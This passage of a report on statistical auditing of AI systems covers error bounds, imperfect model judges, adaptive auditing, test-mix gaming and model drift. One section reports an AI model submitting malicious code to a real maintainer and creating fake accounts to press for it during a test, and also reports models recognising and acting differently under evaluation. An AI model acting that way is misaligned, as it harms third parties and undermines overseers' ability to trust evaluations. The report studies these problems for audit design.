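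If the reviewers found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3% after the first 100 cases and about 0.6% after 500, both at 95% confidence. Accounts differ on whether the 500 include the first 100. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes the second stage as covering "the first 500 prescriptions". If the stages total 600 cases instead, the bound would be 0.5%.

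These figures describe later patients only if they resemble the early ones and the system stays the same. The first 100 are the people who signed up soonest, not a random sample, and they may have simpler skin problems than later patients or be more at ease taking clear photographs of their faces.

A sample with no disagreements is also unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 100 cases would be under 2%. Four disagreements in 100 cases would give an upper bound of 8.9%, and 20 in 500 would give 5.8%. Moving from the first stage to the second would lower the upper bound but leave it far above 0.6%.

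Utah has set numerical thresholds for another company, Legion, whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric medication. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, after which Legion moves to monthly random samples. The thresholds apply to the observed rate, so passing them doesn't show that the true rate meets them. Legion could pass the first with four disagreements and the second with nine, which would give 95% upper bounds on the true disagreement rate of 3.6% and 1.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rates were below 2% and 1%, Utah would have to allow at most one disagreement in the first 250 requests and four in the next 1,000. Under the current rules, a system with a true disagreement rate of 2% has a 44% chance of passing the first threshold.

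An earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews common prescriptions, already has results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months. The figure is 97% if approval by either the first or a second physician is enough to count a renewal as appropriate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic's co-founder also said the company could tune the system to approve more medications, because physicians found some of its refusals overly cautious. If it does, the results so far would not describe the tuned system.

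In its second phase, Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases. A fixed percentage can give a sample that is far too small or larger than necessary, because the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of cases checked. In a month with 200 renewals, finding no errors in the 20 checked would still be compatible with up to 26 wrong renewals, or 13%. With 20,000 renewals, finding no errors in the 2,000 checked would put the upper bound on the error rate below 0.2%.

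## Who decides whether a sampled decision was wrong?

A sample of 299 files yields a failure rate only after somebody has judged each decision right or wrong. This step is called adjudication, and the sample sizes above are based on the assumption that it is free of error.

A reviewer can judge some of the lender's files using the written policy alone. If F-2 capped debt payments at 40% of income, the reviewer could add up the payments and compare the total with the cap. But F-2 also lists a poor repayment history as a ground, without specifying whether one missed payment three years ago is enough. In such cases, the auditor could ask experienced loan officers, wait to see who repays, or have another language model read the files.

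These sources have different weaknesses. A written rule gives consistent answers, but only to questions its authors foresaw. Experts can handle unusual files, but they are slow and disagree with each other. Repayment is a fact, but F-2 isn't about repayment, and an applicant whom the system rightly passed may later lose a job and default. A model can read all 200,000 files cheaply, but somebody has to check how often it is wrong.

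The choice of judge matters less when the rule is precise. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models judged whether a review of a scientific paper had caught an error that the researchers had planted. With a list of the errors, the models' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When they judged without a list whether a reviewer's criticism was justified, the correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58.

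### Correcting for a flawed judge

A judge can miss real failures and can raise false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of correct decisions that it clears. Together they determine the failure rate that the judge reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 1% of the lender's decisions are wrong, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity reads all 200,000. It flags 1,800 of the 2,000 wrong decisions, along with 3,960 of the 198,000 correct ones. The observed error rate is then 2.88%, though only about 31% of the 5,760 flagged decisions are wrong. The lender would seem to be far above its 1% ceiling, even though its true error rate is exactly 1%.

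An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lender, this gives 0.0088 / 0.88 = 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. In practice, people have to estimate the error rates by checking a sub-sample of the judge's verdicts, which makes the corrected rate less certain. Its standard error is approximately

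√[o(1 − o)/n + t²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)²c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)

where o is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity, and n the number of decisions the judge read. People checked m₁ wrong decisions and m₀ correct ones.

Suppose they checked 100 wrong decisions and 500 correct ones, and the judge had flagged 90 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones. The uncorrected 2.88% looks precise, with a 95% margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, because the judge read every file. The corrected 1% has a margin of about 1.4 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.4%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. If specificity were 97.1% instead of 98%, false alarms alone would account for every flag.

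If the reviewers had read 600 randomly drawn decisions, the margin would have been about 0.8 points. They also would not have needed to find 100 wrong decisions to check, which means reading about 10,000 random files at a 1% failure rate. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human checking when the true rate is near 50%. By their formula, a judge would have any advantage at a 1% failure rate only if it correctly labeled about 99% of wrong decisions and about 99% of correct ones.

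Few judges have met this kind of condition, even when it was easier to meet. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Using the judge would have reduced the number of answers humans had to check in only six of the 56 pairings, and in none on a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human checks as using no judge. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge will help, because a judge that approved all of the lender's decisions would be 99% accurate and never find a failure.

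The lender's judge is more useful for finding failures than for counting them. Nearly a third of the decisions it flags are wrong, compared with one in a hundred decisions picked at random, so to correct its mistakes the lender should start with the flagged decisions. The auditor still needs a random sample of the cleared files, because 200 wrong decisions remain among them.

The auditor also can't assume that a judge's error rates carry over from one system to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses and one for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Applying the judge's error rates on one model to the other can lead an auditor to conclude with confidence that the better model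 is worse.

### How ASSERT turns a policy into a rate

Auditors of general-purpose systems often start from a policy much vaguer than F-2, such as a ban on deceiving users. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, August 2026) describes Microsoft software that turns such a policy into test cases and a score. The auditor describes the behaviour and the application in plain language. A language model then drafts a list of observable patterns, such as inventing a source, and marks each as acceptable or not. After people edit the list, the software converts it into scored criteria, which state how much evidence the judge needs before marking a failure.

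A model then writes test scenarios, and another model plays the user in a conversation with the audited system. The judge decides which criteria apply to the conversation and whether each one is met. The conversation complies only if it meets every applicable criterion.

For an audit of deception, the researchers combined six forbidden behaviours with four situations, such as a user who states something false, and generated five scenarios for each combination. GPT-5.5, which also acted as judge, complied in 82% of the resulting 120 conversations. Running more scenarios would make this rate more precise, but it would still describe only the conversations that the test design tends to produce. Fogliato and colleagues require a separate argument for extending it to GPT-5.5's conversations with customers.

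The rate also depended on the judge. On the same 120 conversations, it was 80% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 95% with Grok 4.3. The GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges produced rates only two points apart, but of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10. When the researchers audited all three models, the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 judges each ranked their own model first. Changing how much evidence the judge needed raised the rate for GPT-5.5 from about 80% to over 90%.

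Adding criteria can lower the rate even if the system stays the same. If the judge wrongly marks a failure on each criterion with probability α, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over k criteria is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With ten criteria and a 1% error rate on each, a flawless system would appear to break the policy in 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% of conversations. Errors on related criteria probably overlap to some extent, which would lower this figure. But if the lender's auditor split F-2 into ten checks, even a much lower figure could exceed the 1% ceiling.

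### Applicants who never got a loan

A reviewer can check a refusal against F-2 by reading the file. But the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, because it didn't lend the money. Repayment data can therefore reveal bad approvals but not wrongful refusals. This is called the "selective labels" problem, a name that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces to a 2017 study of bail decisions. The paper also cites findings that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a credit algorithm's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

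*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. If all the refused applicants would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants would be 1.7%. If none would have, it would be 61%. The data alone can't rule out either figure. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that LendingClub, an American platform, issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications.

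Auditors have several substitutes for the missing outcomes, and each rests on an assumption.

| What the auditor does | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|
| Compares approval rates between groups | The groups are equally creditworthy |
| Predicts repayment from accepted applicants with similar records | The lender's decisions used no unrecorded information related to repayment, and similar applicants did get loans |
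| Uses a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the decision | Such a characteristic exists |
| Calculates a range of possible results | Unrecorded information had no more than a stated influence |
| Compares profits on loans to different groups | The lender aims for the same return on every loan |
| Has the lender approve some would-be refusals at random | The lender will bear the losses, and conditions stay similar |

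Comparing approval rates is the easiest check because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out, it requires no outcome data. But it can't distinguish discrimination from a real difference in risk.

Predicting the missing outcomes, which lenders call reject inference, fails when staff base decisions on information that isn't in the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an applicant with a good score whom staff turn down because of a court judgment. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range of possible results for such cases, and a single estimate only under the assumptions in the table. The German bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so it had few comparable borrowers to use in predicting how the refused new customers would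 have behaved.

An earlier analysis of the bank's data relied on the number of months an applicant had lived at the current address. This had no visible effect on acceptance, but it barely predicted repayment. None of the 13 recorded characteristics both predicted repayment and had no visible effect on acceptance. *The price of a weak shadow variable* then calculates ranges for existing customers, allowing a good payer to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad payer with the same records. Of nine factors that had looked significant among accepted borrowers, only the worst credit-bureau class still had a clear direction at 95% confidence.

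*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared profits on 79,251 loans from an American online platform. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that the lender overcharged women relative to their risk. The researchers limit their conclusion to pricing. A lender could turn away minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans fairly, and pass this test.

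Random approvals give the most direct evidence of wrongful refusals. Using loans that a lender had approved at random, Kozodoi and colleagues confirmed that testing a scoring model only on accepted applicants gives misleading results. They also found that reject inference improved scoring only modestly. If the fictional lender approved a random 300 of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, it would learn more about wrongful refusals than from any analysis of its existing loans, but some of those borrowers would default.

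### Disagreement between experts

If outcomes are missing and the policy leaves room for judgement, the auditor has to rely on people. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, matters when failures are rare. Two reviewers who each flagged 1% of files at random would agree on about 98% of them, but their kappa would be about zero.

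*PRBench* (2025), *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), *CoworkerBench* (2026) and *InsightPro* (2026) each measured how well people agreed with one another and with a model judge.

| Study | What they judged | People with each other | Model judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Answers to high-stakes professional tasks | κ 0.589 | κ 0.535 to 0.605 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a model's response broke a rule | 88.9%, κ 0.76 | 86.7%, κ 0.71 |
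| *CoworkerBench* | Checks on the work of AI agents | 73.9% | 81.8% |
| *InsightPro* | Research ideas | Correlation 0.57 | Correlation 0.59 (GPT-6 Astra) |

None of these studies covers real loan decisions, but in all of them a good model judge agreed with a person about as well as a second person did. That agreement doesn't prove the judge is right. In *CoworkerBench*, reviewers failed 8 of 73 runs that the judge had passed. *LitReview Arena* (2026) found that two model judges agreed with each other even on questions where they matched experts poorly, probably because both favoured polished writing. A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first is right.

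Some reports that models judge better than people rely on an unfair comparison. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 experts correlated with one another at only 0.158 on average, while a model judge matched the experts' average score much better. But averaging removes much of the individual raters' noise, so a person might also match the average better than they match another person. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), He, Shan and colleagues made the test fairer on three software tasks by comparing each human rater with the median of the others. The best model judges from the original studies then scored below the human raters overall.

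Experts can also differ in strictness. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted part of a patient's message and asked whether the AI's reply handled the missing information appropriately. Two independent clinicians rated the same 50 replies. One approved 52% and the other 70%, while four model judges approved between 66% and 84%. The failure rate was therefore 48% or 30% depending on the clinician, and a larger sample would not have removed the difference. Physicians in Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah differed in a similar way.

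For the lender, even rare disagreement between reviewers can change the audit's result. Suppose the auditor uses the plan that samples 1,049 decisions and permits five failures. One reviewer finds four wrong decisions and another finds nine, three of which the first also found. They agree on 99.3% of the decisions, although kappa is only 0.46. Only the first reviewer's count supports the claim. If only the three decisions that both reviewers marked wrong count as failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.74%. If all ten that either reviewer marked wrong count, it is 1.6%.

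Before the audit starts, the lender and the auditor should therefore agree on who reviews the files, whether the reviewers work independently, and how to resolve disagreements. A third reviewer can break ties, but the auditor should still report both bounds, because a different third reviewer might have decided otherwise. If both bounds are below 1%, the disagreement doesn't change the verdict. If one is below 1% and the other is above, the policy is too vague to support a 1% claim, and the lender should specify how many missed payments make a poor repayment history. The new wording could apply only to later decisions, because changing F-2 after reading the files would change the claim under audit.

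## Can targeted tests stand in for samples of real use?

A random sample of 299 files will probably miss a problem that affects only a few applicants. Suppose the lender's system misreads payslips from one employer, whose staff submit 40 of the 200,000 applications a year. The sample has about a 6% chance of including one of them. An auditor who suspects the problem can write ten test applications with that employer's payslips and find out the same day. Designed tests can also cover things that have not happened yet, such as an applicant hiding an instruction to the model in a bank statement.

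But designed tests do not give a failure rate for real use. If the auditor writes 200 difficult applications and the system gets 30 wrong, the 15% failure rate depends mostly on how difficult the auditor made them. To estimate the lender's failure rate from that result, the auditor would need to know how often each difficulty occurs among real applicants and whether the written cases are as hard as the real ones. A random sample of real applications contains each difficulty in the right proportion on average, even if nobody knows what that proportion is.

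### Adaptive auditing

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that people who test AI systems often use only 10 to 50 cases. Testers pick each case in light of the earlier results and stop when they think they have seen enough. This makes ordinary significance tests invalid, because an auditor who recalculates the result after every case and is willing to continue indefinitely is certain to see a "significant" failure eventually, even in a sound system. Zhou and colleagues offer a method that controls the risk of a false alarm while letting the auditor choose cases and stop freely.

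The auditor first defines a weak group by a minimum size and a minimum failure rate. For the lender, this could be any group that makes up at least 5% of applicants and has a failure rate above 5%. Such a group can exist even if the lender's 1% claim is true.

The audit then tests two opposed hypotheses:

- No weak group exists. If the evidence refutes this, the auditor has detected a weakness.
- By the time the auditor has used a budget of m cases, the auditor's search will have settled on weak groups. If the evidence refutes this, the system has passed this particular audit.

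The two can't both be true, but both can be false. This happens when a weak group exists and the auditor keeps looking elsewhere.

To test the first hypothesis, the auditor places bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a group that looks weak, draws a random file from it and has somebody judge the decision. The running evidence value is the auditor's current wealth. In the simplest version, the auditor bets that the group's failure rate is some figure b, which is higher than the permitted rate c. The value changes after each file:

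wrong decision: multiply by b / c

correct decision: multiply by (1 − b) / (1 − c)

With a permitted rate of 5% and a bet on 20%, a wrong decision multiplies the value by 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and a correct one by 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.842. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (alpha, or α) and therefore stops when the value reaches 1/α = 20. An invented sequence might run as follows:

| File | Group the auditor chose | Decision | Running value |
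|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-employed | Correct | 0.84 |
| 2 | Income from abroad | Correct | 0.71 |
| 3 | Handwritten payslips | Wrong | 2.84 |
| 4 | Handwritten payslips | Correct | 2.39 |
| 5 | Handwritten payslips | Correct | 2.01 |
| 6 | Handwritten payslips | Wrong | 8.05 |
| 7 | Handwritten payslips | Correct | 6.78 |
| 8 | Handwritten payslips | Wrong | 27.10 |

The value passes 20 at the eighth file, and the auditor reports that a weak group exists. The method doesn't estimate an error rate, and three wrong decisions out of eight would be a poor basis for one. It also doesn't formally identify the weak group, although here the handwritten payslips are the obvious place to look.

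The threshold of 1/α works because the bets can't favour the auditor if the system is sound. In a group that fails exactly 5% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, and in a better group it is below 1. So if no weak group exists, the auditor's average wealth never exceeds the starting stake of 1, whichever groups the auditor picks and whenever the auditor stops. An auditor who always stops on reaching 20 has an average wealth of at least 20 times the chance of getting there. Since that average can't exceed 1, the chance is at most 1/20, or 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality.

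The simple version is slower to detect a weak group if the auditor checks sound groups first. After 30 files from sound groups, the auditor has about 0.006 left and needs six wrong decisions in a row to reach 20, when three would have been enough at the beginning. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the stake between many possible starting points, so that some of it is left when the auditor finds a weak group. They also let the auditor adjust the size of the bet as results come in.

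### What it means to pass

The test of the second hypothesis works the same way with the bet reversed, but it starts only at file m. Before then, the results would look the same whether or not the auditor was about to find a weak group. Zhou and colleagues prove that no procedure with a controlled error rate can do better than chance before that point.

Suppose m is 40 and the auditor now bets on a failure rate of 1%. Each correct decision multiplies the value by 0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.042, and each wrong one divides it by five. To pass, the system needs 73 correct decisions in a row, from file 40 to file 112. If it makes one wrong decision along the way, it needs 39 more correct ones.

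Passing shows only that the auditor's search had not settled on weak groups. If the auditor had looked only at salaried applicants with printed payslips, the lender would have passed easily, but handwritten payslips would still be a problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the auditor's strategy is certain to home in on a weak group whenever one exists, passing becomes equivalent to having no weak group, but only as the budget grows without limit. They cite a description of badly designed red-teaming as "security theater". Readers of a passing result therefore need to know how the auditor searched. One way to test the search would be to plant a known weakness in a copy of the system and see whether the same auditor finds it.

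Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. In some simulations, they made the model weak in chemistry. Adaptive auditors detected this far more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, who frequently passed the weakened model. An auditor who knew the weak subject in advance could finish after 15 to 25 questions, and Zhou and colleagues report valid conclusions from as few as 20 observations. When the model had no weak subject, the better auditors needed more questions to pass it, because they kept finding the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

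They also audited a real language-model pipeline that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. Its output matched human annotations on 88% of 2,268 items, so a large random sample would have put agreement above the audit's 83% threshold. But agreement was below 83% in 11 of the 28 categories and only 58% in the worst. Although the automated auditor was not given the categories' accuracy, it used the text and the results so far to sample more often from the weak ones.

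The guarantee depends on drawing files at random within each chosen group. An auditor who writes the test cases can't be sure that they resemble a random draw. A weakness found in the written cases is real for those cases, but it may affect far fewer than 5% of applicants.

### How the mix of test cases can flatter a system

A company that wants a good result can influence the choice of cases without falsifying any of them. Suppose 70% of the lender's applicants are salaried, with a failure rate of 0.5%, and 30% are self-employed, with a rate of 4%. The overall rate is

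0.70 × 0.5% + 0.30 × 4% = 1.55%

which is above the lender's 1% ceiling. If the lender tells the auditor that only 5% of applicants are self-employed, and the auditor builds the test set to match, the expected rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.68%

Under the plan that tests 1,049 cases and allows five failures, the lender's chance of passing rises from about 0.1% to 29%, even if every test case is realistic and every judgement is correct.

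Across all 500 of deVadoss's simulated deployments, tilting the declared mix towards easy cases raised the average chance of certification from 0.023 to 0.48.

A regulator could discourage this by comparing the declared mix with later traffic and penalizing the deployer for any difference. deVadoss uses a quadratic penalty, which grows with the square of the error in the declared shares. The table gives the results when certification is worth 1 to the deployer. In its last column, "unacceptable" means a true failure rate above 5%.

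| Weight of the penalty | Share of deployers for whom honesty paid best | Chance of certification | Chance that an unacceptable deployment is certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.482 | 0.457 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.384 | 0.342 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.071 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.039 | 0.002 |

Even a heavy penalty leaves some incentive to misstate the figures slightly. If the lender misstates the share of self-employed applicants by one percentage point instead of 25, the error is 25 times smaller but the penalty is 625 times smaller. Small exaggerations therefore remain profitable, but they can hide only a small excess of failures. The penalty works only if somebody outside the company, such as a cloud platform, can see the real traffic. It is most useful for a system that is not yet in service, since an auditor with access to real traffic can sample it directly and needs no declaration.

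### Systems that recognise a test

Test results also mislead if the system treats test cases differently from real ones. If every test application comes from the auditor's account, even ordinary software could send those applications to a better model. Language models can also detect subtler signs of a test, such as suspiciously round incomes.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. A model's score is the chance that it ranks a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

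A model that can recognise a test may still behave in it as it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which voicing suspicion of a test had little effect on behaviour. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

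An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard such results are to interpret. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the incident in a simulation with several models (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Most of the models also attacked, but Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5.

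The newer Claude models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs in the 100 scenarios. The newer models may have become better at respecting limits, or they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. Either would produce these results, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim to know how much each contributed.

An auditor could test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by altering that recognition and keeping everything else the same. Looking only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion would not settle the question, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and those runs may also involve different scenarios from the rest. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness, and the models'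 safety-related behaviour changed. An auditor needs white-box access to run such an experiment.

Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 called its real target simulated, often citing evidence that did not prove this, such as a file showing that the project's maintainer used an AI coding assistant.

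Questioning a model can't replace observing its behavior. In the replays, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where its answer to a separate question was that an attack would harm a real person.

Even partial recognition can distort a measured failure rate. If a system with a true failure rate p recognises a share d of the test cases, and fails less often on those by a fraction ε, the test will on average show a rate of

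p × (1 − d × ε)

In deVadoss's example, p is 6%, ε is 0.6 and the limit is 5%. If the system recognises half of the test cases, the measured rate is 0.06 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 4.2%, and the chance of passing a 400-case audit is 0.087. If it recognises three quarters, the chance rises to 0.330. A larger test makes the system more likely to pass, because it measures the wrong rate more precisely.

### The sealed audit

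deVadoss's answer is the sealed audit, in which the auditor judges a secretly chosen sample of real cases instead of separate test cases. For the lender, it would go like this:

1. Before the year begins, the auditor draws a random list of 1,049 intake register numbers and commits to it by publishing a hash of the list combined with a secret random value.
2. The auditor requests the listed files after the decisions, and independent reviewers compare them with policy F-2.
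3. At the end, the auditor publishes the list and the random value, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the selection never changed.

The result is unbiased because nothing the system can detect depends on whether a case is on the list. Suppose 3,000 of the 200,000 decisions are wrong, a failure rate of 1.5%. Each has the same chance of being on the list, 1,049 in 200,000, so the sample will contain 15.7 wrong decisions on average, which is also 1.5%. Even a system that is very good at spotting artificial tests can lower the failure rate among the sampled cases only by lowering it among all cases. The rate in a single sample can still be higher or lower by chance, so the auditor needs the same upper bound as for any other random sample.

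The sealed sample can also show how good the designed tests were. deVadoss proposes scoring evaluators by the squared difference between the failure rate they predicted and the outcomes in the sealed sample. An evaluator gets the best expected score by predicting the true rate in real use. If the lender's tests before launch had suggested a failure rate of 0.4% and the sealed sample put it near 1.5%, the auditor would know not to rely on similar tests next time, whether the gap came from an easy mix, recognition or something else.

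A sealed audit requires access to every real case and enough of each file to judge the decision afterwards. The list also has to stay secret from the lender's staff, who could otherwise give the selected applications extra attention. Requesting files each month does little to weaken that secrecy, because the cases are chosen at random and the past ones reveal almost nothing about which later ones are on the list. But a sealed audit can't help the lender decide whether to launch the system, since there are no real decisions to sample before launch.

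The reviewers must be independent of the lender. deVadoss acknowledges that a company that controls the judging can corrupt the result however well the auditor conceals the selection, and that no statistical method can fix this. The paper also leaves open the problem that a system's decisions can change the cases it receives later. For instance, loan brokers might learn which documents get applications approved and adjust what they submit. The sample would still describe the audited year, but not necessarily the period after it. deVadoss has tested the sealed audit only in simulations, and proposes trying it next on a real software agent whose work a program can check.

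Finally, sampling real use means accepting the harm from the failures it counts. The auditor finds a wrongful decline only after the applicant has been turned down and perhaps lost the house. The audit did not cause that decline, and the lender can reopen the case as long as the auditor still counts the original decision as wrong. This may be tolerable for loans, where many mistakes can be put right, but waiting for a sample of real attacks on software maintainers would be indefensible. For failures that serious, auditors have to rely on tests in a sealed-off environment, even though the model may detect that they are tests.

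## How soon does an audit result go out of date?

The lender's audit covers decisions on 200,000 applicants up to 30 September 2026. If the result is correct, it will stay correct for those decisions. But the lender will want to cite it in 2027, and readers will take it as a description of the system then in use, so the result goes out of date when it no longer describes that system.

### What can change

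The lender makes some changes itself, such as editing the prompt, replacing the document reader or connecting a new data source. The data can also change without the lender doing anything. If the debt register started to list instalment purchases, for example, many applicants would look more indebted.

The applicants change too. Suppose again that the system is wrong about 0.5% of salaried applicants and 4% of self-employed ones. If a competitor stops lending to the self-employed and they go from 10% to 20% of the lender's applicants, the overall failure rate rises from 0.85% to 1.2%. The lender's claim would then be false for the new applicants, although the system hasn't changed.

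The provider controls most of the other things that can change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's weights, the numerical precision used to store them, the serving software, caching, routing and hardware. The provider's standing instructions to the model can also change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions because of rogue employees or a bad update. It also cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, although at their peak the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

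An audit of an agent can also go out of date when the agent's tools change. In September 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent with different built-in tools. The new version edits a file by replacing selected lines, whereas the old one rewrote the whole file. An audit of how often the old version damaged files would be poor evidence about the new one.

### Version drift and product drift

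Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two kinds of change by a provider. In version drift, a model's name still refers to the same model, but the provider serves it differently. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model the name refers to.

Anthropic documented a case of version drift when it brought back its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Neither company promises to tell an auditor when such a change affects a particular result.

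Product drift can happen quickly. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began routing all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Companies that host other developers' models do this too. Together AI automatically sends requests for some older models to upgraded versions, and Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) announced that requests for Kimi K2.5 would go to Kimi K2.6, at a higher price.

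A deployer can easily miss both kinds of drift because its software keeps requesting the same model name and getting answers in the same format. Providers usually announce redirects on a web page or in a changelog, but Facchini found that the model's response doesn't show them. Version drift often has no public date. Requesting a fixed, dated version helps against redirects. Anthropic makes the firmest promise to keep such versions the same, but even that promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

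### One audit, repeated after a year

Researchers have known for years that models behind an unchanged product name can behave differently over time. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes in each model's behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these versions were openly labelled as different. Facchini instead repeated a bias audit under one fixed version name to see whether the result still held.

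The models played a venture capitalist who reads a startup pitch and decides whether to invest and how much. The pitch, for a language-learning tool, was the same each time except for the founder's name, matching pronouns and university. Each of the 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins. Three of the six universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each of the 216 combinations of name and university ran 25 times, so auditing one model once took 5,400 calls.

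Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, then ran six models again five weeks later with five additional pitches. The audits made 248,400 calls over 13 months and covered models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and, from September 2026, Anthropic.

The main measure is Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two groups relative to the spread of the individual results:

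d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

GPT-4.1 was the only model from the 2025 wave that Facchini could still query under the same name a year later. In 2025, it gave elite founders an average of €16,950 more than non-elite founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so the standardized difference (d) was 0.47. In 2026, the gap was €12,966 and d was 0.37. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a random elite founder would have received more than a random non-elite founder about 63% of the time in 2025 and 60% in 2026.

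Facchini tested nine effects together: the premiums for elite education and for women, five comparisons between origins, and two between countries of study. The overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005, meaning differences this large would arise about once in 200 times if nothing had changed). For example, the premium for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero, and the penalty for a British university shrank by 79%.

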